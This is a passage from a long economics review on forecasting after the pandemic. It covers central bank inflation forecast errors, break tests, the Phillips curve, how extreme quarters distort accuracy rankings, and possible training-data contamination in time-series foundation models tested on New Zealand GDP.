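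The forecaster can also combine the two forecasts instead of choosing between them. If W is the test statistic, the full-sample forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + W) and the post-break forecast gets the rest, which is half at W = 1 and 90 percent at W = 9. In simulations, this combination was more accurate than the post-break forecast alone for nearly all break sizes and dates. With the US data, the combination and the post-break forecast were about equally accurate, because W is already large by the time the test detects a break.

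Like the Bai–Perron procedure, the test cannot find a break near the end of the sample. With a 120-month window, it needs 18 months of data after a break, so a forecaster could not have used it to test for a break in March 2020 until the August 2021 figures arrived.

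## Inflation forecasts after reopening

By August 2021, when forecasters could first have used that test on March 2020, their main problem was inflation, which had barely reacted to the shutdown. US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 1.4 percent over 2020, then 4.5 percent over 2021 and 4.7 percent over 2022. Inflation repeatedly exceeded forecasts, as it would after a location shift, and no single month stood out as April 2020 did for employment. Treatments built for a few extreme months do little to correct such repeated errors.

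### The size of the errors

These are some of the largest misses at three central banks. The Federal Reserve figures are median projections from its policy committee, the FOMC:

| Forecast | Predicting | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC, December 2020 | US core inflation over 2021 | 2.7 points |
| FOMC, December 2020 | US core inflation over 2022 | 2.8 points |
| FOMC, December 2021 | US core inflation over 2022 | 2.0 points |
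| European Central Bank (ECB), December 2021 | Euro-area inflation, first quarter of 2022 | 2.0 points |
| Bank of England, August 2021 | UK inflation, fourth quarter of 2022 | 8.2 points |

The rows are hard to compare because the horizons differ and the European figures include energy. The ECB was forecasting only one quarter ahead, and its error was the largest at that horizon since the projections began in 1998, according to *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022). The Bank of England had expected inflation to peak at 4.0 percent at the end of 2021, but it reached 10.8 percent a year later.

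Gourio and Sarma (2025), in *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, found that the FOMC's average absolute error one year ahead rose from 0.28 percentage points before the pandemic to 1.39 afterwards. Private forecasters did no better, with the error in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rising from 0.34 to 1.54. Households had been much less accurate than the professionals before 2020, but were more accurate in 2020–24. Their inflation expectations rose as soon as the pandemic began, while the professionals' fell.

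*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that forecasts had deteriorated by about the same amount at all seven. Bernanke concluded that global shocks mattered more than anything specific to Britain. That seems right, but similar models could also produce similar errors, and Bernanke allows that the central banks may have shared weaknesses.

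### Why the surge looked temporary

*Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025) describes what Fed economists knew at each stage. In March 2021 the staff already expected supply bottlenecks and an unusually tight labour market, but they thought these would add little to inflation. They forecast core inflation of 2.2 percent for the year.

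Core prices then rose by about 0.55 percent a month from April to June. More than 70 percent of the acceleration since March came from motor vehicles and travel-related services. A shortage of computer chips was holding back car production, and travel prices were recovering from their pandemic lows, so the staff had good reasons to treat the jump as temporary. From July to September the monthly rate fell to 0.25 percent, which seemed to confirm that it was. The rate then rose to 0.45 percent in the last three months of the year, and price increases spread to more categories.

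The Fed staff raised their forecast for 2021 from 2.2 to 3.1 percent in July and 4.0 percent in October. Their forecast for 2022 was 2.8 percent in January of that year and 3.8 percent in March, well short of the outcome. Discussing the Bank of England, Bernanke warns that forecasters who make small changes to their previous forecast can be slow to recognise a structural change. The Fed staff's revisions were large by past standards, but they also lagged behind inflation.

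Faster indicators would have given forecasters only limited help. Year-on-year inflation is an average of four annualized quarterly rates, so if the quarterly rate jumps from 2 to 6 percent, the year-on-year rate rises to only 3 percent in the first quarter. *Forecasting in turbulent times*, by Giannellis, Hall and colleagues, shows that an autoregression on quarterly rates captured the 2021 upturn sooner than one on year-on-year rates, for both the euro area and Britain, but its coefficients were estimated on data up to 2023, which forecasters in 2021 did not have. Quarterly rates can also mislead. The annualized quarterly rate of US core inflation went from nearly 7 percent in the spring of 2021 to 3 percent in the summer and 5.5 percent in the autumn, so a forecaster relying on the latest quarter would have thought the surge had ended by September.

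### Dividing the errors by cause

Central banks take some variables as given, such as energy prices, and usually set them to the path that futures markets imply. Suppose a model forecasts inflation as b·x̂, where x̂ is the assumed rise in energy prices. The actual rise is x, the true pass-through is b\*, and the model leaves out another shock, s. The forecast error is then

b·(x − x̂) + (b\* − b)·x + s

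Afterwards, the forecaster can calculate b·(x − x̂), the part of the forecast error that comes from the wrong assumption about energy prices. The rest is the sum of the changed coefficient's effect, (b\* − b)·x, and the missing shock, s, which the forecaster can't separate using the data. For example, suppose b is 0.1 and energy prices rise by 40 percent instead of the expected 10. The model forecasts 1 percent inflation, and the outcome is 6. The wrong assumption explains 3 of the 5 points. The other 2 could come from a pass-through of 0.15 instead of 0.1, or from a shock that added 2 points while the pass-through stayed at 0.1.

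Chahad and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the errors in the ECB's inflation forecasts up to early 2022 to incorrect assumptions, mainly about energy. In the first quarter of 2022, these assumptions accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.0-point error. They linked the remainder to supply bottlenecks, price rises in reopened services and a tighter labour market than expected. They estimated that bottlenecks added about 0.5 points to inflation in non-energy industrial goods in the second half of 2021, and that underestimates of GDP growth explained very little of the forecast errors.

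The assumptions explained less of the forecast error as 2022 went on. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023), in *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, put the unexplained share at 50 percent in the third quarter and nearly 100 percent in the fourth. The fourth-quarter share was of a smaller total error, which was by then back within its pre-pandemic range.

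The evidence of a changed relationship is better for energy itself. Wholesale electricity prices had historically taken three to twelve months to reach consumers, but in some countries they now did so almost at once. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, found that even given the actual oil and gas prices, the ECB's models would have forecast too little energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. Government price measures and different kinds of energy contract probably explain part of this, so it may not be a lasting break.

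The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) divides the peak error of 8.2 points roughly as follows:

| Cause | Points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | 4 |
| Prices of other countries' exports, with the usual effect on UK inflation | Almost 1 |
| Extra effect of those export prices in this episode | 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | About 1 |

The Bank counts the extra 2 points as a global factor, but they amount to a pass-through about three times as strong as its models assumed. Its staff estimated the 2 points from which components of consumer prices had risen, so the figure is less certain than a model calculation. The energy estimate comes from a model that the Bank improved after the episode, but energy would be a major cause in any reasonable model, because the gas prices used in the August 2021 forecast were 77 percent below the actual price a year later.

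The Bank has more trouble explaining why the forecasts it made since mid-2021 were too low, by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation two years ahead and nearly 3 points for wage growth. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in several of these forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The Bank thinks that workers and firms responded to high inflation by pushing wages and prices up further. In one model, this second-round effect added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023.

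Peneva and colleagues attribute much more of the Fed's error to the model. An equation estimated on data up to 2019 predicted only a small part of the rise in core inflation, even when they gave it the actual unemployment gap, import prices and energy prices after 2020. The likely causes include supply constraints, poor measures of labour market tightness and prices that responded more strongly than usual when demand grew quickly. The staff could not say how much each contributed. Their result is consistent with the ECB's, because core inflation excludes the energy prices that caused most of the European misses.

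### Could a test have found the break in 2020?

Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Detection of Structural Breaks* that central banks might have reacted sooner to rising inflation if they had tested for a break differently. Standard tests have very little power at the end of a sample, and they don't use what economists may already know about a shock that could have caused a break. Their method starts from that knowledge and repeats the test as new data arrive. Their simulations suggest that it would have identified a break in inflation by the end of 2020, whereas the Fed and the ECB still regarded the surge as temporary in 2021.

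A break is easier to detect when its date is known. Suppose the mean of a series rises by one standard deviation of its shocks, and we have six months of data since then and a long earlier sample. A test at the known date, with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, detects the shift about 69 percent of the time. With the threshold for a search over the middle 70 percent of the sample, about 2.93, the same test would detect it only 32 percent of the time, and such a search would normally exclude the last six months anyway.

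Repeating the test every month from March to December 2020 would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 percent. Raising the threshold to about 2.56 brings the risk back to 5 percent, but it lowers the chance that the six-month test detects the shift from 69 to 46 percent. An economist who starts a new round of testing after every large shock also has to include the shocks that changed nothing when calculating the risk of a false alarm.

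An alarm in 2020 might also have misled policymakers about the direction of inflation, which is a more serious problem. US core inflation that year was lower than the Fed staff could explain with their usual model, and the first upward surprise they describe was the March 2021 figure, published in April. A break in mean US inflation found in data up to December 2020 might have been real, but it would more naturally have suggested that inflation had fallen.

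Detecting a break also would not have shown how long the change would last. In *What Do Long Data Tell Us About the Inflation Hike*, Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe estimated how much the permanent component of US inflation rose between 2019 and 2021. Their estimate was 0.51 percentage points with data starting in 1900 and 2.38 with data starting in 1955. A plausible reason for the difference is that the earlier decades include more short bursts of inflation, so a model estimated on them is more likely to classify a new burst as temporary. The later fall in inflation fits the smaller estimate better, but in 2021 economists could have defended either sample.

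Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, argue that by late 2021 the Bank of England's one-step forecast errors were large and all in the same direction, a sign of a shift. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row have the same sign by chance one time in 16. Castle and colleagues find that replacing the usual intercept corrections with a trend that changes slope would have forecast UK inflation accurately. Such a trend helps while inflation is climbing, but the forecaster has to change it again quickly at the peak.

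### How 2020 distorted inflation models

Economists who re-estimated their models in 2021 faced another difficulty, because output had collapsed in 2020 while inflation hardly moved. Suppose inflation normally falls by 0.2 points when output is one unit below normal, and we have 80 quarters in which output has a variance of 1. We then add a single quarter with output 20 units below normal and inflation only 0.5 points lower. The least-squares slope is

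(80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5)/(80 + 20²) = 26/480

or about 0.05. Inflation now seems almost unrelated to output, which is a bad starting point for forecasting a boom.

Elena Bobeica and Benny Hartwig found in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling* that parameters estimated on euro-area data changed notably with the pandemic, both in single equations for inflation and in VARs. Their VAR handled the shock better with Student-t errors than with normal ones.

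To see why this helps, take a VAR with n series in which all the errors in a given period share one Student-t scale. In estimating the coefficients, each period gets a weight of

(ν + n)/(ν + Q)

where ν is the degrees of freedom and Q is the sum of squared errors, measured in normal units and adjusted for correlations. With ν and n both equal to 4, an ordinary quarter has a Q of about 4 and a weight of 1. If output alone is 20 units from its forecast, Q is at least 400 and the weight drops to 0.02. Giving the extreme quarter that weight in the example brings the slope back to 0.18.

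The same formula reduces the weight on 2021 observations much less. If inflation is two standard deviations too high and the other three series are normal, Q is about 7 and the weight is still 0.73. This is sensible if inflation has shifted, because those observations are needed to estimate the shift. But Student-t errors don't move the long-run mean by themselves, so a VAR with fixed coefficients can recover from the distortions of 2020 and still forecast too little inflation for the next two years.

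### Did the Phillips curve change?

The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack, the amount of unused capacity in the economy. The version that Peneva and colleagues use is roughly

π(t) = α·π(t−1) + (1 − α)·π\* − β·(U(t) − U\*) + Z(t) + ε(t)

Here π is inflation, π\* its long-run trend, U the unemployment rate and U\* the level of U that puts no pressure on prices. Z stands for supply shocks, such as a jump in import prices. Before the pandemic, β was small, so even very low unemployment added little to inflation.

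Economists have three main explanations for what happened after 2020, and each implies a different way for inflation to come down:

| Explanation | What caused the surge | What lowers inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The slope broke | β rose and stayed higher | Higher unemployment, which now has a stronger effect at any level |
| The curve is non-linear | β is large only when workers are very scarce | A slight easing of an extremely tight labour market |
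| Supply shocks moved the curve | Z rose and β stayed the same | Recovering supply, even if unemployment hardly changes |

There is some evidence for a steeper slope in Britain. In forecasts from 2011 to 2024, the Bank of England seems to have underestimated the effects of low unemployment on inflation and of wages on prices. But the Bank warns that these tests are sensitive to the period chosen. They also compare only two variables at a time, so a supply shock that coincided with low unemployment could produce the same result.

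The disinflation in the United States is hard to explain with a steeper Phillips curve alone. Headline inflation fell by about 4.5 points from its peak in June 2022, while unemployment rose by only 0.5 points. If unemployment had caused the whole fall, each additional point of unemployment would have lowered inflation by 9 points. In July 2022 the Fed staff forecast that inflation would fall by 4.9 points by the end of 2024 and unemployment would rise by 0.8 points, because they believed that supply problems had caused much of the surge and that the long-run inflation trend would stay fairly stable. This was one of their best forecasts of the period, and it is good evidence for the supply explanation because they made it beforehand.

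A non-linear Phillips curve could also allow inflation to fall with little rise in unemployment. When workers are very scarce, a cooling economy may reduce job vacancies before it raises unemployment. Many economists therefore measure labor market tightness by the number of vacancies per unemployed person, which rose extraordinarily during the reopening. Replacing the unemployment gap with this ratio in the Fed staff's model adds only 0.15 percentage points to predicted inflation in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022, although some outside estimates are much larger.

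Part of the disagreement comes from how economists measure supply shocks. A large upward shift of the Phillips curve while unemployment is low looks like a steep section in a plot of inflation against unemployment, so an economist who leaves out some of the supply shocks will find too much non-linearity. Peneva and colleagues point out that one well-known study found no role for non-linear terms once it included a measure of supply disruption. That measure is also flawed, because energy and used-car prices account for 95 percent of its variation. Another measure, based on Google searches for "shortages", hardly varied before the pandemic.

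The Fed staff mainly favour the supply explanation but see some contribution from non-linear effects. They see no strong evidence that the inflation process has fundamentally changed. Goods inflation surged in 2021–22 and slowed markedly in 2023 as supply chains recovered. Since May 2023, the spread of individual price changes has looked largely like that of 1995–2020. Even so, the staff raised their estimate of trend inflation from 1.7 to 2.0 percent, and they say it will take years of data to show whether that change is permanent.

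Benigno, Morana and Tirelli, in *Introduction to the special issue on macroeconomic regime changes*, lean more towards a new regime, with weaker growth and more inflation. Their reasons include ageing populations, reduced trade and the cost of moving away from fossil fuels. These reasons concern future supply shocks and don't require a different Phillips curve. Research in the same issue shows how a temporary shock can look permanent for a while. In the euro area, the effect of supply-chain disruptions on consumer prices peaks 18 to 24 months after the shock. In Britain, firms change prices more readily during large shocks, which makes inflation more volatile but less persistent.

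UK inflation was nonetheless more persistent than the Bank of England expected, and the Bank thinks there may have been a lasting change in how wages and prices are set. Workers may have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay, or firms may now set higher prices for a given rise in wages. In its central forecast of November 2025, the Bank still assumes that the extra persistence will fade by the end of 2027.

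## How the treatments compare in forecast accuracy

Forecasters usually rank methods by their average squared error, which in pandemic data depends almost entirely on a few quarters. Galvao's simple rule for UK growth had an RMSFE of 0.29 percentage points in 2019 and 11.36 in 2020. Their squares are 0.08 and 129, so 2019 contributes less than 0.1% of the two-year total. A rival rule with errors twice as large in 2019 would still have the lower RMSFE over both years if its 2020 figure was 11.34.

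### How one quarter reverses a ranking

Take two models and 20 quarters, one of them extreme:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in each of 19 ordinary quarters | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Miss in the extreme quarter | 10 | 9 |
| RMSFE, all 20 quarters | 2.29 | 2.24 |
| Average absolute error, all 20 quarters | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Model A's errors are half the size of B's in 19 quarters out of 20, but B has the lower RMSFE because its error is smaller in the one extreme quarter. Someone who cares mainly about crises might prefer B, but one quarter is very little evidence that B would do better in the next crisis. A has the lower mean absolute error here, but that measure doesn't always favour the model that is more accurate in most quarters. If the errors in the extreme quarter were 20 for A and 10 for B, B would have the lower mean absolute error too, at 1.45 compared with 1.48.

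Significance tests can't establish which treatment forecasts better either. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test of equal accuracy, divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error. If the difference is D in one of T quarters and practically zero in the others, the average and its standard error are both about D/T. The statistic is then about 1 however large D is, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. With k such quarters, all favouring the same model, the statistic is about √k, so a significant result requires roughly four of them. In most countries the pandemic had only two or three.

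The simplest remedy is to report ordinary and extreme periods separately. Another is to plot the running total of A's squared errors minus B's. If the extreme quarter is the eleventh, the total falls by 0.75 a quarter to −7.5, jumps to 11.5, then falls again to 4.75. The positive final total means that B had the smaller squared error overall, but the steady falls show that A was more accurate in every quarter except the eleventh.

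A few months can also dominate the log scores that economists use to judge density forecasts. In the pandemic year that Carriero and colleagues examined, forecasts with constant volatility scored 8,167 log points below those with stochastic volatility, and more than 90 percent of that gap came from the first four months.

Rossi's advice to test accuracy over short periods also applies to comparisons, because the better forecaster can change over time. Private forecasters underestimated the severity of the 2007–09 recession more than the Federal Reserve did, but the Fed then overestimated the recovery more. Rossi and Raffaella Giacomini developed a fluctuation test to detect such changes. It compares two forecasts in rolling windows and uses the largest test statistic. Searching many windows raises the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 3 when each window covers 30 percent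 of the evaluation period.

The pandemic weakens this test too. The standard form measures the variability of the differences over the whole evaluation period. In the example, their standard deviation is 4.3, nearly all of it due to the extreme quarter. A window of six ordinary quarters then gives a statistic of −4.5/(4.3 × √6), or about −0.4, even though A was better in all six. An economist would have to leave the extreme quarter out of the test to detect A's advantage.

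### GDP nowcasts with and without 2020–21

Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026) report a real case of such a reversal in *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*. They nowcast quarterly US GDP growth from 30 daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly series, or 398 predictors including lags. Their method, StarTime, is a penalised regression that can merge neighbouring lags, for example by replacing three monthly values with one quarterly value. They compare it with MIDAS-ML, another penalised regression for mixed-frequency data, and with two simple forecasts.

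The data run from 1992 to mid-2025. With an estimation window of 105 quarters, the results cover 26 quarters, eight of them in 2020 and 2021. These are the RMSFEs in percentage points, calculated from the published mean squared errors:

| | All 26 quarters | 2020–21 | Other 18 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarTime, corrected for shrinkage | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.66 |
| MIDAS-ML | 2.7 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| First-order autoregression | 3.7 | 6.5 | 0.54 |
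| No change from last quarter | 4.0 | 7.1 | 0.59 |

StarTime was the most accurate of these four methods overall but the least accurate in ordinary quarters. Even the no-change rule, which used no data from the quarter being forecast, was more accurate in those quarters. The eight pandemic quarters account for more than 90 percent of every method's total squared error.

Much of StarTime's weakness in ordinary quarters came from having too many predictors. When Corillon and colleagues chose 49 predictors in advance, StarTime's error in those quarters fell to 0.41, close to MIDAS-ML's 0.39, and it kept its lead in 2020–21. With the smaller set, data from the current quarter seemed to make MIDAS-ML less accurate, as its RMSFE over all 26 quarters was 1.9 with those data and 1.7 without them. Outside 2020–21, the data reduced its RMSFE from 0.47 to 0.39, as expected.

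No method was significantly best overall or in the ordinary quarters alone. Corillon and colleagues used revised data and set the limits of the pandemic period according to where the models' errors were largest. This is a sensible way to isolate the problem, but it guarantees that errors are smaller in the remaining quarters.

### Volatility scaling against no treatment

Testing how a treatment affects later forecasts requires estimation data that include the collapse and an evaluation period that excludes it. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* does this with ten quarterly US series from 1959 to the third quarter of 2025, including GDP, consumption, investment, wages, prices and the federal funds rate. The first forecasts start from the fourth quarter of 2020, which gives 19 forecasts one quarter ahead and 16 one year ahead.

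Six of the 19 models are enough to compare the main treatments. The log score covers all ten series jointly, and a higher (less negative) score is better. The absolute errors are divided by those of a naive forecast in the estimation data so that series in different units can be averaged. Lower errors are better.

| Model | Log score, one quarter | Absolute error, one quarter | Log score, one year | Absolute error, one year |
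|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First software package* | | | | |
| Constant volatility, normal errors | −15.08 | 1.05 | −18.23 | 1.45 |
| Constant volatility, Student-t errors | −14.11 | 0.97 | −17.21 | 1.38 |
| Stochastic volatility, normal errors | −13.21 | 0.95 | −17.11 | 1.39 |
| Stochastic volatility, Student-t errors | −13.41 | 0.96 | −17.63 | 1.38 |
| *Second software package* | | | | |
| Constant volatility, no treatment | −15.94 | 1.10 | −17.80 | 1.31 |
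| Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | −16.19 | 1.10 | −18.76 | 1.39 |

The last two rows show the direct test of scaling, in which the untreated model did at least as well as the scaled model on every measure. One year ahead, the untreated model assigned about 2.6 times as much probability density to the outcomes, and its absolute errors were 6 percent smaller. Its one-year point forecasts were the best of all 19 models.

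This result is surprising for a method designed to protect forecasts from the 2020 data, but it comes from very few forecasts. If the quarterly difference in log scores had a standard deviation of 1, its average over 19 quarters would have a standard error of about 0.23. The one-quarter gap of 0.25 would then be only about one standard error. The one-year gap is larger, but those forecasts overlap, so 16 of them contain much less information than 16 independent ones.

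The untreated model may have had better density scores because the shocks of 2020 raised its estimate of normal volatility. This would have widened its forecasts and given more probability to the inflation surge and the rapid rise in interest rates. It wouldn't explain the model's better point forecasts. The result also comes from quarterly data, in which the collapse and rebound fill only two or three observations, whereas Lenza and Primiceri built their method for monthly data.

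The prior and software seem to have mattered more than the scaling. A VAR from a third package, also with constant volatility and normal errors, scored 1.2 points below the untreated model one quarter ahead and 1.6 points below one year ahead. Chan similarly found, when comparing shared and separate volatilities, that an apparent advantage came from the prior.

The evidence is clearer for letting volatility change, or at least for allowing extreme shocks. In the first package, stochastic volatility improved the one-quarter score by almost 1.9 points, and Student-t errors alone gave about half that improvement. One year ahead, Student-t errors alone improved the score nearly as much as stochastic volatility did. Adding Student-t errors to a model that already had stochastic volatility slightly lowered the one-quarter score in all six such comparisons. Carriero and colleagues also found that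 constant volatility did worst in every period from 1975 to early 2021, so the older and newer evidence agree on this point.

None of the 19 models drops the pandemic quarters or gives them dummy variables. Carriero and colleagues scored the missing-data method only up to February 2021, and Cascaldi-Garcia compared how dropping, dummies and scaling affect responses to a credit shock, not forecast accuracy. To rank all four treatments, an economist would need to keep the series, lags, prior and forecast origins fixed and change only the treatment.

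### Rankings that depend on the variable

In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026) forecast 20 quarterly US series with data up to the third quarter of 2024. Their model adds three common factors with changing volatility to a VAR. The factors persist from quarter to quarter in only one of the model's two versions. The benchmark is a large VAR with stochastic volatility but no factors.

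Counting the series for which each version had smaller squared errors than the benchmark, one quarter ahead, gives:

| | Ordinary quarters since 2000 | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent factors | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Factors without persistence | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The version with a more persistent factor forecast better than the other during the financial crisis but worse during the pandemic. A plausible reason is that the 2008–09 recession lasted for several quarters, so it helped to assume that weakness would continue. In 2020 a rebound followed the collapse within a quarter, and a persistent factor would have carried the collapse into the forecast for the recovery.

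The gains also varied widely between series. In 2020–21, the version with persistent factors reduced the squared error by 31 percent for consumer prices and 83 percent for the gap between three-month Treasury yields and the federal funds rate. It raised the error by 55 percent for manufacturing and trade sales. The choice of treatment therefore depends on which series matter most to the forecaster.

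Relative accuracy also depended on the forecast horizon and the date within the pandemic. The version with persistent factors beat the benchmark by 11 and 17 percent for two producer price series one quarter ahead, but all the factor models did worse than the benchmark one year ahead. For price series generally, the version without persistent factors was more accurate at first, but the version with them overtook it during 2021, when inflation kept rising.

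These results are less informative about the years after the pandemic. Hiraki and colleagues group the 11 quarters since the start of 2022 with 72 earlier ordinary quarters, so the first column mostly reflects the economy before 2020.

### Rankings that depend on the score or the estimation window

Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, report separate results for inflation before, during and after the pandemic. They forecast US consumer price inflation one to 12 months ahead from about 120 monthly series, using five methods that keep only the most useful predictors. None gives the pandemic months special treatment. For three of the methods, these are the one-month errors relative to a first-order autoregression, where a figure below 1 is an improvement:

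| | RMSFE, 1990–2019 | RMSFE, 2020–21 | Absolute error, 2020–21 | RMSFE, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from the lasso | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Broken adaptive ridge | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The lasso, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a similar amount, was the least accurate of the five methods before the pandemic, the most accurate during it and fourth afterwards. Two of the other methods shrink large coefficients less. That helped them in normal times, but in 2020–21 it may have made them rely too heavily on predictors that were moving in unprecedented ways.

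In 2020–21 the adaptive lasso's average absolute error was 7 percent lower than the autoregression's, but its RMSFE was 29 percent higher because some of its misses were much larger. Four of the five methods were less accurate than the autoregression by squared error, but all five were more accurate by absolute error.

Cubadda and colleagues estimated these models on the latest 41 years of data. When they used all the data since 1960, the adaptive lasso's ratio for 2020–21 fell from 1.29 to 1.01. The six-month ratio for broken adaptive ridge fell from 1.21 to 0.93, taking the method from much worse than the benchmark to better. The period covers only 24 months, so a few forecasts can cause such a change.

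The choice of method mattered less at longer horizons. Three months ahead, all five methods had the same RMSFE ratio to two decimal places, 1.05 in 2020–21 and 0.95 in 2022–25. Running totals show that broken adaptive ridge gained most of its one-month-ahead advantage over the autoregression between 2000 and 2010, which its average for 1990–2019 does not show.

### Pre-trained models and what they had already seen

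In a newer approach, developers train a large neural network on a huge collection of time series from many fields. Forecasters then apply it to their own series without estimating a model on local data. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three such models (Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT) on year-on-year growth in New Zealand's GDP and three broad sectors.

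Each forecast was for one quarter ahead and used only the past values of the series. Chronos and Moirai came in three sizes each, which makes nine models with the two simple benchmarks. The table gives the average rank by RMSFE across the four series, where 1 is best:

| | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, medium size | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Chronos, smallest size | 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
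| Automatic ARIMA model | 4.25 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| TimeGPT | 7.75 | 7.25 | 8.75 |
| No change from last quarter | 7.25 | 9 | 4.25 |

The no-change rule came last for every series in 2020–22. Afterwards it beat, on average, TimeGPT, all three versions of Chronos, and ARIMA (an autoregression that can also include differencing and past errors). Moirai did well throughout. In 2020–22, the absolute errors of its medium-sized version were a quarter to a little over a third of the no-change rule's. Even so, the difference in accuracy was not significant at the 5 percent level for any of the four series, as expected when a few quarters dominate the results.

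More seriously, these may not have been forecasts at all. The papers describing the three models first appeared in 2023 and 2024, so the models' training data could easily have included 2020 and 2021. The training data for Moirai and TimeGPT contain economic series. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the New Zealand series themselves may have been in the training data, which may have affected the results. Even if they were not, a model trained on other countries' GDP during the collapse and rebound of 2020 would have had the advantage of information that no forecaster had in April of that year.

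The results for goods-producing industries add to the suspicion. Moirai's medium-sized version had an RMSFE of 3.8 points over the 12 quarters of 2020–22, against 14.5 for the no-change rule. With an RMSFE that low, no single forecast can have missed by more than about 13 points, even if the other 11 were perfect. Yet growth in this sector changed by at least 19 points in some quarter. The no-change rule's errors are the changes in growth, and its average errors imply at least one that large.

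Moirai could have forecast some of these swings without having been trained on the data, since year-on-year growth rises mechanically a year after a collapse. Past growth rates provided no similar basis for forecasting the first fall. The low error is therefore a good reason not to treat Moirai's pandemic results as real-time performance, though it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the data.

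Moirai's advantage over the no-change rule was smaller in the later period. For national GDP, the medium-sized model's average absolute error was about 68 percent lower than the rule's in 2020–22 and 39 percent lower from 2023 to September 2024. This could be because the model had less exposure to the later data, or because conditions were calmer, which makes the no-change rule harder to beat. Seven quarters are too few to tell, and again none of the four differences was significant. A clean test would use only figures published after the models' training had ended, so it could not cover the pandemic.
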